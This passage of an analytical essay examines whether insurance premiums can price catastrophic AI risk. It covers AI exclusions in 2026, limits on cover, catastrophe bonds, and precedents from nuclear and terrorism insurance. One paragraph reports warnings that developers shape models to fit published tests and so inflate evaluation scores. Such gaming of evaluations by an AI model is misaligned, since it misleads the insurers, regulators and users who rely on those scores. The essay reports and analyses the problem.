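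A separate policy for catastrophes would make the price easier to read. But if the true annual risk was 0.04 per cent, an insurer that charged a quarter of the right price would still make a profit in 99.96 per cent of years. Its accounts, like the logarithmic score, would rarely reveal the error. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that insurers in a competitive new market may underprice on purpose to gain customers and data. The business that judges the risk also may not be the one that pays the claims. *Investigating an insurance for AI startup*, for example, describes a plan for a managing general agent, which writes policies that another company pays out on.

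An insurer covers only what its client is legally liable for. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance probably won't work without liability. If liability depends on proving negligence, an insurer can save money by making negligence harder to prove. According to Trout, some cyber insurers have provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client. The same practice in AI would deprive anyone scoring an evaluator of the records they need.

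### What AI insurers cover in 2026

Most existing business policies don't mention AI, so insurers generally accept that they cover it, but this is changing. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. By April, state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage.

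Some specialists do insure AI. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June, and Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself. Google has arranged AI cover for its cloud customers with Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re, although Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* calls such deals the exception. The specialists cover only up to $25 million to $50 million per client. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, while Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement out of its own funds.

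Those limits are far below the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. An insurer with a $300 million limit pays the same whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to find out which is more likely.

Insurers also lack loss data. CSIS reports that generative AI fails three of the nine tests insurers use to decide whether a risk is insurable: the largest possible loss, how often losses happen, and whether the insurer can see what its client is doing. Trout replies that every new risk starts without loss data, and that testers can attack an AI system cheaply, which nobody could do to a nuclear plant. Trout is more worried that the technology changes too fast for old losses to predict new ones.

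Tests help only if they are accurate. Weil expects insurers to use the work of outside AI evaluators, but the premium was supposed to reveal how lenient those evaluators are, so the argument is partly circular. According to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re has warned that developers increasingly shape models to suit the published tests, which inflates scores. Still, an insurer, unlike a developer, has a reason to hire the stricter evaluator.

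### When the insurer can't pay

An insurer with $5 billion loses the same amount in a $500 billion catastrophe as in a $5 billion one. For the worst losses, it is therefore in the same position as the evaluator who had only $5 million to pay its penalty. Weil accepts this, noting that Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. CSIS adds that one flaw in a widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once, in which case spreading risk across many clients wouldn't help.

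Catastrophe bonds would secure the money in advance. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose that investors put up cash, which a separate company holds in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a regular fee, and they lose money if a defined catastrophe occurs. If investors accept 2 percentage points a year above the safe interest rate, and would lose everything in a catastrophe, they break even at an annual probability of about 2 per cent. The investors' own estimate is probably lower, since they want to be paid extra for taking risks. If the bond is traded, its price would also reflect changes in opinion before any catastrophe, though it could overshoot, as the ABX index did for the safest mortgage securities.

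Another proposal would make every frontier developer liable for part of any catastrophe that one of them caused. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this would encourage companies to monitor one another. Developers understand the technology better than any insurer, so one that had to pay for a competitor's failure might evaluate that competitor unusually strictly.

Governments can cover losses that private companies can't. Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory government scheme with fees based on risk, but acknowledged that even governments cannot pay for an existential catastrophe.

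### Sixty-nine years of nuclear insurance

American utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants until they could get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry liability insurance and committed the government to covering losses above the insurers' limits. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, which inspects plants and charges more for those it rates as riskier. Trout reports that the pool's ratings correlate with the regulator's reports and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private.

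A 1981 study calculated from nuclear insurance premiums that insurers were assuming one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years, whereas Rasmussen had estimated one in 20,000. Trout cites a 1992 analysis of accident data to argue that the insurers were closer to the truth, even though they had almost no losses to learn from.

The insurers were probably closer than Rasmussen for the plants of the 1970s, because Three Mile Island melted down so early. But at the insurers' rate of 1 in 400, American plants would have had about 11 serious accidents since then, and none has had a meltdown. The worldwide rate of melted cores is a tenth of the insurers' rate and five times Rasmussen's. The insurers' inspections may have helped make later accidents rarer. Premiums also usually cover expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty, so insurers may have thought the rate was lower than the one they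 charged for.

Either way, the insurers were not lenient, and anyone who compared their premiums with the official estimate in the 1970s would have had reason to question the estimate. But the limits on their cover protected them from the full cost of the worst accidents, and the pool's maximum cover has hardly grown since 1957, after adjusting for inflation.

Insurers did much worse with dangers they hadn't considered. Before 11 September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Comparing their prices would not have exposed the mistake, because every insurer that included terrorism for free had made it. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport then rose more than 275-fold per dollar insured. In the Covid pandemic, life insurers coped fairly well because they had modelled pandemics, but many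 business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns.

Policies that cover AI without mentioning it carry the same danger today. The Edinburgh Futures Institute warns that this "silent coverage" exposes insurers to losses they have neither modelled nor set money aside for. Regulators could require insurers to estimate the cost of specific AI disasters, as the US terrorism insurance programme does for attacks. Weil would also make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, which would put their estimates on record even for disasters they refuse to cover.
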